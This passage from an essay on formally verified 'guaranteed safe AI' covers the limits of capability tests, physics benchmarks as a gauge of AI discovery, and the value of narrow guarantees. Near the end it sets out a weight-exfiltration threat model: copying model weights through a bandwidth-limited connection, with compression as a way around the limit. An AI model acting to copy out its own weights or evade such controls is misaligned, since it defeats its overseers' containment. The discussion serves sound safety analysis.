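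Evaluators should also end the guarantee before AI reaches the ceiling, because a test can easily miss a rare ability. If a model fails all 50 tasks on a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Flawed tests can understate a model's ability. Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32 per cent on CritPt, a physics benchmark, and 47 per cent on the physics part of another. Sous and colleagues then had physicists re-grade six widely used tests. Of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 contained physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as high as 94 per cent after corrections.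 A regulator who had planned to end a guarantee once scores reached 80 per cent could have kept it in force long after it should have lapsed.

### Whether today's AI is still within Ammann's range

Ammann's range stops at AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The strongest models are probably past the lower end, since even an open-weight model can now carry out long attacks on simulated company networks, but the upper end is harder to judge.

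AI has reached the level of leading physicists at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that would each typically take a world expert up to a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60 per cent in preliminary September results. Soon afterwards, GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent. When the researchers showed the model the official solutions to the rest, it found mistakes in several of them, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3 on average. An evaluator who tested models twice a year could have missed this change entirely.

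AI is much less reliable at complete research projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gives agents 56 tasks that 42 physicists drew from their own research. The agents must review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 26 configurations tested passed more than 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The agents failed mainly because of loose reasoning and limited expert intuition, and rarely for lack of knowledge.

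According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (4 December 2026), no AI has yet led a major discovery in physics. The gluon formula in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) comes closest to Ammann's limit, but it follows from known theory and nobody can exploit it.

The public models of December 2026 are therefore probably still within the range if "physical principle" means a fundamental law. This is less certain if the term also includes surprising consequences of known laws, such as a new way to disturb a memory chip. The companies' unreleased models may be closer to the limit than any that outsiders have tested.

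A direct test of the ceiling would be difficult to design. Suvrat Raju, who led the work on *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that physicists had run out of well-defined calculations hard enough to challenge AI. He could still ask it about open research, he said, "but that's not an evaluation", since nobody has the answers. For hardware, evaluators could use effects that engineers have found but not yet published. They could give an AI a chip's design and ask it to predict the effect and write a program that triggers it. An experiment would show whether the program worked.

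Such a test would suit the DNA machine better than any physics exam, because the machine's guarantee depends on what AI can do to a few particular chips. Ammann's limit also covers only discoveries made by computation. An AI with a laboratory could make discoveries by experiment without passing that limit, so a scope statement should also specify what equipment an attacker's AI may have.

### Whether a narrow guarantee is worth having

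Writing down a guarantee's conditions and exclusions can make it look too narrow to matter, but it also makes it harder for advocates to switch between narrow and broad claims, as Hatfield-Dodds complained they do. If an advocate claims that the approved-list machine would prevent an engineered pandemic, anyone can point to the entry about other machines.

The value of a narrow guarantee depends on how much of the danger passes through the system it covers. In the laboratory example, the guarantee removes seven-eighths of the laboratory's risk, but it might remove almost none of the world's risk, because a determined customer can go elsewhere. The same guarantee on every DNA synthesis machine would matter a great deal, although its wording would hardly change.

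Some systems already have a bottleneck that a proof can cover. Suppose a company stores a model's weights, one terabyte in total, on computers with a single connection to the outside. A proof that no more than one gigabyte a day can leave through that connection covers very little. It doesn't restrict what the AI intends or what it tells its users, but it does mean that copying the weights out through the connection would take about 1,000 days, unless someone found a way to compress them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists such limits among the best uses of formal verification, and predicts that verification will "secure substantial portions of vulnerable components" without eliminating all risks.

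A guarantee can also be strong because it is narrow. Moon and Varshney note that if an agent can run any command on a computer, a proof about its permitted actions rules out very little. If it can take only four simple kinds of action, the proof can rule out a lot. But an agent with so few options may be much less useful, and its owner will be tempted to add more.

Ammann also expects narrow guarantees to help rivals cooperate. Two countries that don't trust each other might still agree to limit the computing power used in a training run if each could check the other's compliance without seeing its secrets. A broad promise to develop AI safely would be much harder to check.

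The narrowness objection is strongest against the name "guaranteed safe AI". A researcher who works on the approach called it a misnomer in a comment on Ammann's essay, because the method is one imperfect layer of protection among several. Manufacturers could avoid the problem by naming the property they have proved. For example, a customer would know what "makes only sequences on the board's list" means, though it sounds less impressive than "provably safe".
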